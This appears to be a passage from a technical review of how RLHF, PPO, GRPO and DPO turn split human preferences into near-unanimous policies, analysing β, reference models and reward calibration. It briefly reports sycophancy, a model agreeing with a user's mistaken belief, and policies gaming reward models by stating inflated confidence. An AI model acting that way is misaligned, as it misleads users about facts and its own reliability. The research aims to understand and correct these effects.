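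In the paper's application, the behaviour is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Sycophancy can increase even when answers that correct the user score higher on average, if some of the agreeable answers score very highly. For the 70/30 split, a vote between one example of each view therefore can't settle how often the policy will take either view. The spread of scores across responses affects the policy, even though the spread of opinions about a single response does not.

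### When the policy matches the votes

For the policy to answer 70/30, the policy log-odds must equal the preference log-odds, which requires

log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) = (1 − 1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

At β = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the reference model must give A and B equal probability. Other combinations work only by coincidence. If the reference model gives A 20% of the time, a β of about 0.38 raises that to 70%. On another prompt with the same reference probabilities, where the public splits 60/40, the same β gives the majority's answer only 42% of the time. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time, no value of β can lower that to 70%, because the reward can only push A higher.

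When the public is evenly divided between two answers, the margin is zero, so the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. If the reference model gives one of the answers 95% of the time, so does the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, the penalty's strength has no effect on the relative frequency of equally rewarded answers.

A reference model that gives every response equal probability isn't realistic for most prompts. Xiao and colleagues note that neither a pretrained model nor one fine-tuned on written answers comes close to this uniform distribution. It would also be undesirable, since nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless.

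Whether the policy sharpens the preference also depends on both terms. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) rightly cautions that the formula for the optimum does not by itself establish that the policy is more concentrated than people's own responses, because that depends on the reward, the reference model and the human distribution used for comparison. At β = 0.1, though, the exceptions are extreme, since the reference model would have to favour B by more than about 2,050 to 1 to keep the policy from giving A more than 70% of the time.

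### Why the scale of the reward matters

The reward and β appear in the optimum only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt has no effect. Calibration matters because it fixes the unit of reward. If a margin of 0.85 represents a 70/30 split in votes, then at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response by 70/30. At β = 0.1, it changes the odds as much as a margin of 8.5 would at β = 1. If developers rescale the rewards before training, the stated β no longer has this interpretation.

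Xiao and colleagues use the equivalence to suggest a more favourable reading of β. Real reward models often overfit their training data, and β might correct the learned reward, giving a better estimate of the true one. In that case, they write, its effect on the bias is relatively minor. But an overfitted reward model typically has margins that are too large, which calls for a β above 1. A β of 0.1 would be the right correction only if the margins were a tenth of their proper size, so that people really split 99.98/0.02 on pairs for which the model predicts 70/30. Bai and colleagues' reward models at Anthropic were nowhere near that under-confident.

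A small β also magnifies errors in the votes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in raters' judgements changes the vote shares, then the fitted reward differences, and then the relative odds of responses in the best policy. If such a shift raised A's share from 70% to 75%, the preference odds would rise from 2.3 to 3, a factor of about 1.3. At β = 0.1, the policy's odds would rise by a factor of about 12.

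### What common values of β do to a split

Slocum and colleagues state the optimum for two answers in terms of the votes themselves. If a share p of the population prefers a response, then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

With a calibrated reward model, e^r is proportional to p, the population's preferences, so the best policy is proportional to the reference model's probabilities times p^(1/β). Developers reportedly typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. For example, if 80% of people prefer one response to another and the reference model gives both equal probability, the policy at β = 0.1 gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time.

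Much smaller majorities can also make the policy strongly favour one response. Xiao and colleagues note that at β = 0.1, a response preferred by more than 70% of people gets a probability above 99%. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a majority of about 61% is enough. With the same reference model, a 51/49 split becomes roughly 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues expect that when people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the best policy will still use one of them nearly all the time. This follows at the low end of their range of β if the split is slightly uneven. If the split is exactly even, the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the two words.

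With more than two answers, p becomes the share of people who like a response best, provided that one score per response can reproduce everyone's choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey question on how to reduce income inequality, with four options that get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. At β = 0.1, and with a reference model that gives each option equal probability, the policy gives the most popular option 99.996% of the time and the other three, which got 45% of the votes, a combined 0.004% of the time.

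Anyone who knows the policy's exact probabilities, the reference model's and β can still reconstruct the vote split. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the policy's log-odds for A are 8.47, and multiplying by β gives 0.85, the log-odds of a 70% share. But a user who only reads the answers would see B about once in 4,800 tries, and at β = 0.01 less than once in 10^36.

One practical reason to keep β small is that it lets training correct the reference model's bad habits. Suppose 99% of people prefer a careful answer to a careless one, but the reference model gives the careful answer only 1% of the time. At β = 1 the two terms cancel, and the best policy gives the careful answer half the time. At β = 0.1 it does so practically always. But the same small β also turns a 70/30 split into near-unanimity, because the objective scales small and large margins by the same factor.

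Sharpening may even be useful if the dissenting votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues point out that overweighting the majority then removes noise, much as a majority vote would. But the formula applies the same exponent to a 70/30 split whether people differ in taste or 30 of them misread the question.

### Collapse through the reference model

Xiao and colleagues trace preference collapse mainly to the reference model's probabilities. For any fixed reward and β, the policy's probability for A relative to B approaches 0 or 1 as the reference model's does. Since the reference model has had no preference training, how strongly it favours one response may be unrelated to what people prefer.

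One test of how lopsided reference models are used two generated responses to each prompt in a set of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. It measured the probability of the first response as a fraction of the total probability of the two. For both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, these fractions were mostly close to 0 or 1. The reward model's predicted shares for the same pairs were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1.

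They suspect the cause is the length of the responses. A language model computes the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability tends to fall exponentially with length. Responses of equal length can also differ enormously in probability. If the reference model gives each token of B a probability 10% higher than the corresponding token of A, then over 100 tokens B becomes almost 14,000 times as likely. With a 70/30 vote for A, the reward multiplies A's odds by only 2.3 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 4,800, but the best policy still gives B roughly three times as often as A.

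This measurement compares pairs of exact texts, however, and is weak evidence of how often the reference model expresses each view. Suppose the model expresses views A and B equally often, but always words A the same way and words B in 1,000 equally likely ways. The text for A is then 1,000 times as likely as any one text for B. If all the wordings of B have the same score, the reward changes the total probability of each view, and at β = 1 the best policy expresses view A 70% of the time. A policy can therefore represent both views well even when the probabilities for sampled pairs are near 0 or 1. Showing that a reference model makes a minority view disappear would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

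### Reference model, penalty or target

The three main explanations for why policies lose minority answers each focus on a different part of the formula. Xiao and colleagues mainly blame the reference model. This is correct at β = 1, where the policy's log-odds differ from those of the votes only by the reference log-odds. It is a poor explanation at β = 0.1, and the reference model's bias can also favour the minority answer. For example, replacing a 20/80 reference model with an even one would raise A's frequency from 99.92% to 99.98%, leaving even less of B.

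Slocum and colleagues point to the make-up of the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Maximising reward plus entropy alone, with an entropy coefficient of 1, would give an exact 70/30 split. But β controls both terms, so raising it to 1 to get enough entropy also gives the cross-entropy term a weight of 1, which pulls the policy towards responses that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose separate coefficients for the two terms.

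This explains well why no choice of β can make the policy match the votes across many prompts. The paper's claim that the KL term itself biases the policy towards the majority is less convincing, because without that term the policy would never give B at all. The bias towards A comes from the reward, and at the usual settings the entropy part of the penalty is too weak to offset it.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue for looking at the whole target distribution. In the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they say that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define this target, whichever algorithm optimises it. They calculate that when two responses have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, setting β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely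 as the other. For a calibrated reward model, the same difference means that the higher-reward response is preferred about 52.5% of the time.

They also show that two responses are equally likely in the target when β equals the difference in reward divided by the opposing difference in reference log-probability. If the reference model favours B 80/20 and the vote favours A 70/30, that value is 0.85/1.39, or about 0.61. The policy mostly gives B above this value and mostly A below it. In a small simulation with two high-reward regions, they predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

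GX-Chen and colleagues show that a model flexible enough to represent the target distribution exactly will reproduce all of its peaks under either the reverse or the forward KL divergence. Its diversity therefore depends on whether the target has more than one peak. People commonly attribute lost diversity to the usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. Textbooks often call it "mode-seeking", meaning that it favours one peak of a distribution and misses the rest. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses, is said to cover every peak. These descriptions come from fitting simple shapes, such as a bell curve, to complicated distributions.

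A forward KL penalty has a different target, proportional to π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This target also concentrates on the highest reward as β shrinks, but much more slowly than the reverse KL target. In the 70/30 example with an even reference model, A's frequency is about 68% at β = 1, 94% at β = 0.1 and 99.4% at β = 0.01. The type of penalty therefore affects how much of a divided vote the policy preserves at a given β, though neither type reliably gives 70/30.

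Considering the whole target policy explains both the cases that the other two accounts cover and those they don't, but it doesn't show which part to change. When answers are short and the reference model's probabilities for them differ only moderately, dividing the reward by a small β causes most of the miscalibration. For long texts, the reference model's probabilities can differ so much that they outweigh even a tenfold magnification of the votes.

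### What perfect optimisation leaves out

These results depend on the assumptions that the policy can represent any distribution over responses for every prompt and that fine-tuning finds the best of these distributions. Xiao and colleagues state both as working hypotheses.

Real policies use the same parameters for all prompts, so training can't set the odds for each prompt separately. If people usually prefer the shorter of two answers, the policy may learn to be brief in general, even on prompts where most people want detail. And if the policy can't represent its target exactly, the closest distribution it can represent, as measured by the reverse KL divergence, may cover only one of the target's peaks.

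Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, A's frequency has to rise from 50% to 99.98%, and it passes the correct share of 70% on the way. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping can therefore reduce the bias but not remove it, because the optimum stays the same. Different prompts would also pass their correct shares at different times.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* offers a way to separate error caused by the objective from error caused by imperfect training. It measures concentration by the probability that two answers drawn from the same distribution are identical, which is 58% for a 70/30 split and 99.96% for the optimum at β = 0.1 with an even reference model. The objective therefore adds 42 percentage points. If the trained policy instead answers 95/5, the probability is 90.5%, so imperfect training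 has reduced the excess by about 9 points. This is a calculation, not an experimental finding, but it shows that a policy can look less collapsed than its objective requires only because training fell short.

Imperfect training can also make the problem worse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several random seeds and values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer. In most of them it was 1, which the model had favoured before training.

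GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but by their own formula, equal rewards should leave the ratio of 1s to 2s the same as in the reference model. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain why some runs ended on 1, but not why any ended on 2. Something in the training process must have moved those runs away from the optimum.

Random sampling is a plausible cause of entropy loss during training. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, which preserves their ratio, but an actual update relies on a limited number of sampled responses. They study a simplified case in which a model repeatedly trains on its own output and every response earns the same reward, so there is nothing to learn. The average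 change per step is zero, but expected entropy still falls, under a condition on how entropy varies along each update. The result also holds when every response earns −1, which might be expected to spread the probabilities out.

For example, a policy might start by answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. If it happens to sample A more often than usual, it becomes slightly more likely to answer A, and the next sample comes from this updated policy. The frequency of A drifts randomly until it nears 0% or 100%, where the policy almost never samples the other answer and so has little chance of returning. If nothing opposed this drift, roughly 70% of training runs would end with a model that always answers A and 30% with one that always answers B, so only the average across runs would remain 70/30. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model counteracts the drift, but only weakly when β is small.

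## What PPO does with a calibrated reward model

PPO has to find a good policy from a limited number of sampled answers. Most of its steps preserve a calibrated reward margin, but some implementations rescale it, and a popular successor to PPO can discard the margin's size.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the policy and the reference model both answer A half the time, the reward model scores A at 0.85 and B at 0, and β is 0.1. For simplicity, let each answer be a single token.

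PPO first samples a batch of answers from the policy, about half of them A, and the reward model scores each one. The margin at this point is exactly what the 70/30 vote implies.

PPO then subtracts the KL penalty, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), from each score. The penalty starts at zero because the policy starts out identical to the reference model. Once the policy answers A 70% of the time, the penalty is 0.03 for A and −0.05 for B, so the penalised scores are still 0.76 apart and PPO keeps making A more likely. The penalised scores become equal only when the policy answers A 99.98% of the time, which is the optimum for this β.

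PPO then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates the policy's average penalised score on the prompt, and PPO subtracts this estimate from each answer's penalised score. At the start the average is 0.42, so A's advantage is +0.42 and B's is −0.42. The two advantages are still 0.85 apart, since PPO subtracted the same number from both scores. A poor critic adds noise to the updates but doesn't bias them toward either answer.

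Finally, PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the average of

min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ), with ρ = π_new(y) / π_old(y)

Here Â is the advantage, ρ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, and the clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, raising A's probability from 50% to 60% improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing until the next batch. The limit is the same whether the margin is 0.85 or 4. If PPO makes several passes over a batch, both margins may reach the limit, and a narrow majority then moves the policy as far as a lopsided one. Clipping slows the policy's approach to the optimum without changing the optimum itself.

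### Dividing by a standard deviation

Some implementations divide the reward model's scores by their standard deviation s before subtracting the KL penalty, to keep update sizes stable. This has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by s. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 3 lowers A's frequency at the optimum from 99.98% to about 94%. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises it so much that B appears about once in 23 million answers.

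The value of s depends on all the prompts and responses in training, so the same 70/30 vote can lead to different policies with different training sets. If developers keep re-estimating s from the policy's latest responses, the effective β also changes during training. It falls if the responses' scores become more similar.

Dividing by s also cancels any calibration that scales every score by the same factor. Suppose a reward model is overconfident and all its margins are twice as large as they should be. Halving every score corrects the margins but also halves s, so r/s doesn't change. A correction can affect the policy only if it changes some margins relative to others.

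PPO implementations often normalise the advantages too, by subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The advantages already include the KL penalty, so the division scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor. Within a batch, an answer pair with a margin of 4 still has a bigger gap in advantage than one with a margin of 0.04.

### Group normalisation in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the advantage of answer i:

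Â_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / ( std(r) + ε )

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores, and ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

In a group of four A and four B answers, a margin of 0.04, as for a 51/49 vote, puts the mean score 0.02 above B's. The standard deviation is also 0.02, so the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B. With a margin of 4, as for a 98/2 vote, both figures are 2 and the advantages are the same. An uneven group gives other values, such as +0.58 and −1.73 for six As and two Bs, but these don't depend on the margin either. On a prompt with only two distinct scores, GRPO therefore keeps only which answer the majority prefers, so a calibrated reward model and a wildly overconfident one produce the same advantages if they rank the answers the same way.

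With three or more distinct scores, GRPO keeps some of the information. Suppose a third of the group is a bad answer, C, with a score of −5, and the rest is split evenly between A and B. The advantages are then 0.87 for A, 0.54 for B and −1.40 for C. The gap between A and B is 0.33 with C in the group and 2 without it, so the weight that GRPO gives to a 70/30 vote depends on which bad answers the policy produces.

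GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation but usually applies the KL penalty separately, so a small standard deviation weakens the penalty relative to the rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that this happens as a policy concentrates on one answer. In the 70/30 example, the standard deviation is 0.42 when the policy answers 50/50 and 0.08 when it answers A 99% of the time, so the division multiplies the margin by 2.4 in the first case and by 12 in the second. Under the usual rule, the policy's log-odds are the reference model's plus the margin divided by β. The paper also finds that GRPO's stationary policy combines rewards and reference probabilities differently, so calculations based on the usual rule do not carry over to GRPO.

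### Expected reward and the advantage of being frequent

Maximising expected reward without a penalty leads to a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examine how a policy gets there. They consider a policy that chooses among a few outcomes, has a separate adjustable number for each, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, they prove that

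d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

The policy learns from an outcome only when it produces that outcome, so each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability. This favours outcomes that are already frequent. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, and that its root cause is not poor exploration or badly chosen settings.

For two answers with margin m, where the policy gives A with probability q, the right-hand side is 2q(1 − q)m, so the push towards A is strongest at 50/50 and fades as B becomes rare. With two answers, the theorem implies that the odds of A eventually grow only in proportion to training time, which is much slower than the exponential divergence between the two probabilities that the paper's abstract describes.

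Training can make the policy favor one of two equally good answers, even when the reward model is perfectly calibrated and scores them the same, because it also removes bad answers. If A and B are the only answers and have the same score, both advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. With a third, worse answer, A and B both have positive advantages, and the more frequent one grows faster. Suppose the policy starts with A at 30%, B at 20% and a worthless answer at 50%. By the time the worthless answer has fallen to 1%, the equation gives a split between A and B of about 83/17, up from 60/40 at the start.

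Sinha and colleagues write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, provided the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and the best policy then gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the guarantee is weak for minority answers, which may still be extremely rare.

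Random sampling also makes the policy drift towards a single answer, as Huang and colleagues describe. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study a simple policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for anything else. They prove that without a KL penalty, the policy's expected distance from an even spread over valid answers never shrinks, even after every answer is correct. They tested this on a one-layer transformer that had to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, the model eventually produced the same path in all 100 attempts at each pair of endpoints. A stronger penalty preserved more paths but lowered accuracy on the training data.

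PPO's critic should reduce this drift. Once all sampled answers earn 1 and the critic predicts 1, their advantages are zero and the reward no longer moves the policy. The method Wang and colleagues analyse has no critic, so it keeps reinforcing whichever valid answers it happens to sample.

To counter the effect of frequency, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its probability, which they estimate from its share of a GRPO group. In their idealised setting, the policy then settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. They tested the method with Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with a known set of valid answers, each earning a reward of 1. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the correction raised the share of valid answers recovered from 16% to 44% in a task on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% in one on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% in one on Boolean expressions. Both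 versions had a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

The method would need a further change to turn a calibrated reward model's scores into matching frequencies. Scores of 0.85 for A and 0 for B would give B no probability, and adding 5 to both, which leaves the predicted 70/30 vote unchanged, would give 54/46. The rewards would have to be proportional to e^r, where r is the score, which makes them 7 to 3 in this case. In a group of ten with seven As and three Bs, dividing each reward by its answer's frequency (7 by 0.7 and 3 by 0.3) gives 10 for both answers, so neither has an advantage. Free text creates another difficulty because two answers rarely have identical wording, so someone must decide which ones count as the same outcome. Sinha and colleagues also caution that the correction does not directly apply to PPO with a learned critic.

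### Rare answers and early stopping

PPO can only use a reward model's scores for answers that the policy produces. If B has a probability of 1% and each prompt gets eight samples, B is absent from 92% of the groups. B's score can't affect training in those groups, even if the reward model has learned it perfectly. In GRPO, eight identical answers all get the same score, so the group produces no reward signal.

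This matters most when the policy rarely gives the answer most people prefer. Suppose 70% of people prefer B, which the policy gives 1% of the time. Even if B appears in every batch, clipping at ε = 0.2 removes the incentive to raise its probability by more than a fifth per batch. At that rate, a one-token answer needs about 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%, whereas an answer that starts at 50% can gain ten percentage points in one batch. A run that ends early may therefore leave the majority's answer rare because the policy rarely produced it at first.

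Early stopping can also help calibration. In the gradient equation of Sinha and colleagues, the margin determines how fast the policy moves, so the policy moves further in the same time on prompts with larger majorities. Suppose a policy starts at 50/50 on three prompts with votes of 51/49, 70/30 and 95/5, and learns each prompt separately with no KL penalty. When it matches the 70/30 vote exactly, it gives the majority answers 51%, 70% and 89% of the time, so all three prompts are close to preference matching at the same moment. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would change these frequencies only slightly.

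This result depends on the policy starting evenly split between the two answers. If the policy had started with A at 20% on a 70/30 prompt, A would have reached only 33% by then. The result also depends on the reward margins affecting how fast the policy changes. GRPO's advantages are the same for all three prompts, so under idealised GRPO all three majority answers would reach 70% at the same time.

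### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Sinha and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues among studies that found less varied responses after RLHF. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the finding that RLHF makes models overconfident. These findings are about older models, and comparing a model before and after RLHF cannot by itself separate the effect of the reward model from that of the other training choices.

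A newer comparison holds the starting model and the source questions fixed. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, with GRPO and with DPO, each for 1,600 steps. The training data came from seven benchmark tasks, with 5,000 examples from each. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, divided by the total probability it gave all the options. On open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave "Yes".

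They report two measures of how well confidence predicts correctness. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
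| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training clearly gave the best calibration. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a model trained on 70 copies of A and 30 of B would learn to give A a probability of 70% and B 30%. The difference is easy to see among less confident answers. In the second-lowest tenth of answers by confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the GRPO model was right 54% of the time with an average confidence of 100%, while the supervised model's accuracy and average confidence were both 61%.

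In the table, GRPO and DPO both lowered the calibration error, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that both methods made the model's confidence less reliable. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what GRPO does to a well-calibrated model. Xie and colleagues extend their theoretical argument to PPO but did not train a model with PPO.

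The experiment also provides little evidence about calibrated reward models, because GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the optimal policy under this reward is nearly certain whenever the model can identify the correct answer. If the model learns to be certain and remains so on questions it gets wrong, we would expect it to be overconfident on hard questions.

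### Correcting a bias towards confident wording

Leng and colleagues address the question more directly, because they change the reward model and test whether the policy changes as a result. They study stated confidence, which the model rates from 0 to 10 after answering a question. On CommonsenseQA, models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while their versions before preference training used more of the scale.

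Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models favour responses that state high confidence. To test this, they took pairs of responses from RewardBench and attached random confidence ratings, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Between two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, even when the benchmark marks that response as the worse of its pair. A policy trained on such a reward can raise its score by stating high confidence.

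They propose two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair: the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r, each with a high rating h and a low rating l. The loss is

−E[ log σ( R(y_c, h) − R(y_c, l) ) + log σ( R(y_r, l) − R(y_r, h) ) ]

It trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence rating from the response, obtains a score r̂ for the rest, and compares that score with a running average r̄ of earlier scores:

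r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the policy states 90% confidence in a response, the reward rises by 0.8 when the response scores 1 point above the average and falls by 0.8 when it scores 1 point below.

The experiments trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. In the modified set, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence rating. A control used PPO on the modified prompts with the original reward model, so it differs from PPO-M only in the reward model. These are the results on CommonsenseQA when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. AUC is the same measure as AUROC.

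| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Llama3-8B | PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| Llama3-8B | PPO, modified prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Llama3-8B | PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Llama3-8B | PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |
| Mistral-7B | Before PPO | 77.4% | 0.163 | 0.560 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 77.5% | 0.177 | 0.559 |
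| Mistral-7B | PPO, modified prompts | 77.6% | 0.177 | 0.567 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO-M | 76.3% | 0.116 | 0.530 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO-C | 75.9% | 0.131 | 0.543 |

Training with the calibrated reward model also made the policy better calibrated. Calibration error fell from 0.222 to 0.121 for Llama3-8B and from 0.177 to 0.116 for Mistral-7B, with little change in accuracy. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, also changed little. Llama3-8B scored 8.05 with PPO-M and 8.00 with ordinary PPO.

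The AUC results are less encouraging, because all the values are close to 0.5 and neither remedy raised AUC above that of the model before PPO. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 77% and was right 77% of the time would have no calibration error, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone spot a mistake. Much of the improvement on this test may therefore come from lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The paper's general statement that ordinary PPO worsens calibration is too strong, since PPO lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error here.

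Calibration in PPO-M is different from calibrating a reward model to preference shares. PPO-M changes which of two responses gets the higher score, and PPO readily follows a change in ranking. Calibrating to preference shares often changes only the margin between the scores. For example, if 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, calibration might lower the reward model's margin from 2 to 0.85. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the optimal policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time at either margin. PPO-M's success is therefore not evidence that a policy would reflect a correction to the margin alone.

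None of these experiments varies only the reward model's calibration and then measures how often the policy gives each answer on contested prompts. Such a test would need two reward models that rank all responses identically but differ in their margins, and prompts with enough votes to establish the real split. It would also need reward normalisation turned off, because dividing by the standard deviation would remove any uniform difference in scale between the two models' rewards.

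## What DPO does with conflicting preference labels

Because DPO trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, conflicting votes act directly on the probabilities of the answers.

### The loss and the implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

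Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry margin. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the best policy gives the DPO loss:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ) ]

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

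For the running example, let h be the policy's log-odds of A over B minus the reference model's. The implicit margin is then βh. If a share p of the votes on the pair goes to A, the average loss is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

The slope of the loss in h is β(σ(βh) − p), so the loss is lowest where βh equals log(p/(1 − p)). For a 70/30 vote, the implicit margin βh is then 0.85, which predicts 70% for A and is perfectly calibrated. But with β = 0.1, h has to be about 8.5, so the policy's odds of A rise about 4,800-fold. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the policy prefers A with the same 99.98% probability as before. The same network is calibrated as a reward model but sharpened as a policy because the reward margin is h multiplied by β, while the policy's log-odds shift by the full h.

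The minority's votes still affect the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss weights each comparison more heavily the more strongly the implicit reward favours the rejected response. At the start every vote has a weight of 0.5, so 70 votes for A outweigh 30 for B by 35 to 15. Once A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.85, a vote for A has a weight of 0.3 and a vote for B has a weight of 0.7. Each side then totals 21, and the policy stops changing. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weights can make the language model degenerate. In this example, the balance would stay at 70 to 30 whatever the margin, and A's odds would rise indefinitely.

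### One label per pair

The balance depends on having votes for both answers, but in most datasets a pair has just one vote. If that vote is for A, the loss is −log σ(βh), which keeps falling as h grows, so no finite h minimises it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty stops restraining the policy when every label prefers A to B. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference share of 100% requires an infinite reward margin, and the best policy for that margin never gives B, whatever the value of β. Small samples often produce unanimous labels even where people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three votes will all be for A about half the time. A single vote is always unanimous, and if 70% of people prefer A, it goes to B 30% of the time. In those cases, DPO pushes the policy towards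 B without limit.

In their test of the argument, a policy chose among three options, a, b and c, and the data contained one comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always chose a, at every penalty strength they tried. The test used no language model and no conflicting labels, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show how close a real training run gets to this result.

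Each vote for A gets less weight as h grows, but the weight falls far too slowly to protect B. When h reaches 8.5 and B has fallen to one answer in 4,800, the weight has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.3. It reaches 0.01 when h is about 46, and by then A's odds have risen by a factor of about 10^20. The weight depends on the implicit margin, and with a small β that margin is still modest when the policy is already practically certain.

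A policy can preserve the 70/30 split even when each pair has only one label, if it generalises across similar pairs as a reward model can. Suppose it applies the same implicit margin h to 100 prompts with one vote each, 70 for a short answer and 30 for a long one. Then h settles at 0.85. A policy that can tell the prompts apart can instead fit each label separately, with h rising on the 70 prompts and falling on the other 30. Early stopping favours the shared solution if the policy learns the general tendency before it memorises individual prompts. Repeated passes over the same data make memorisation more likely.

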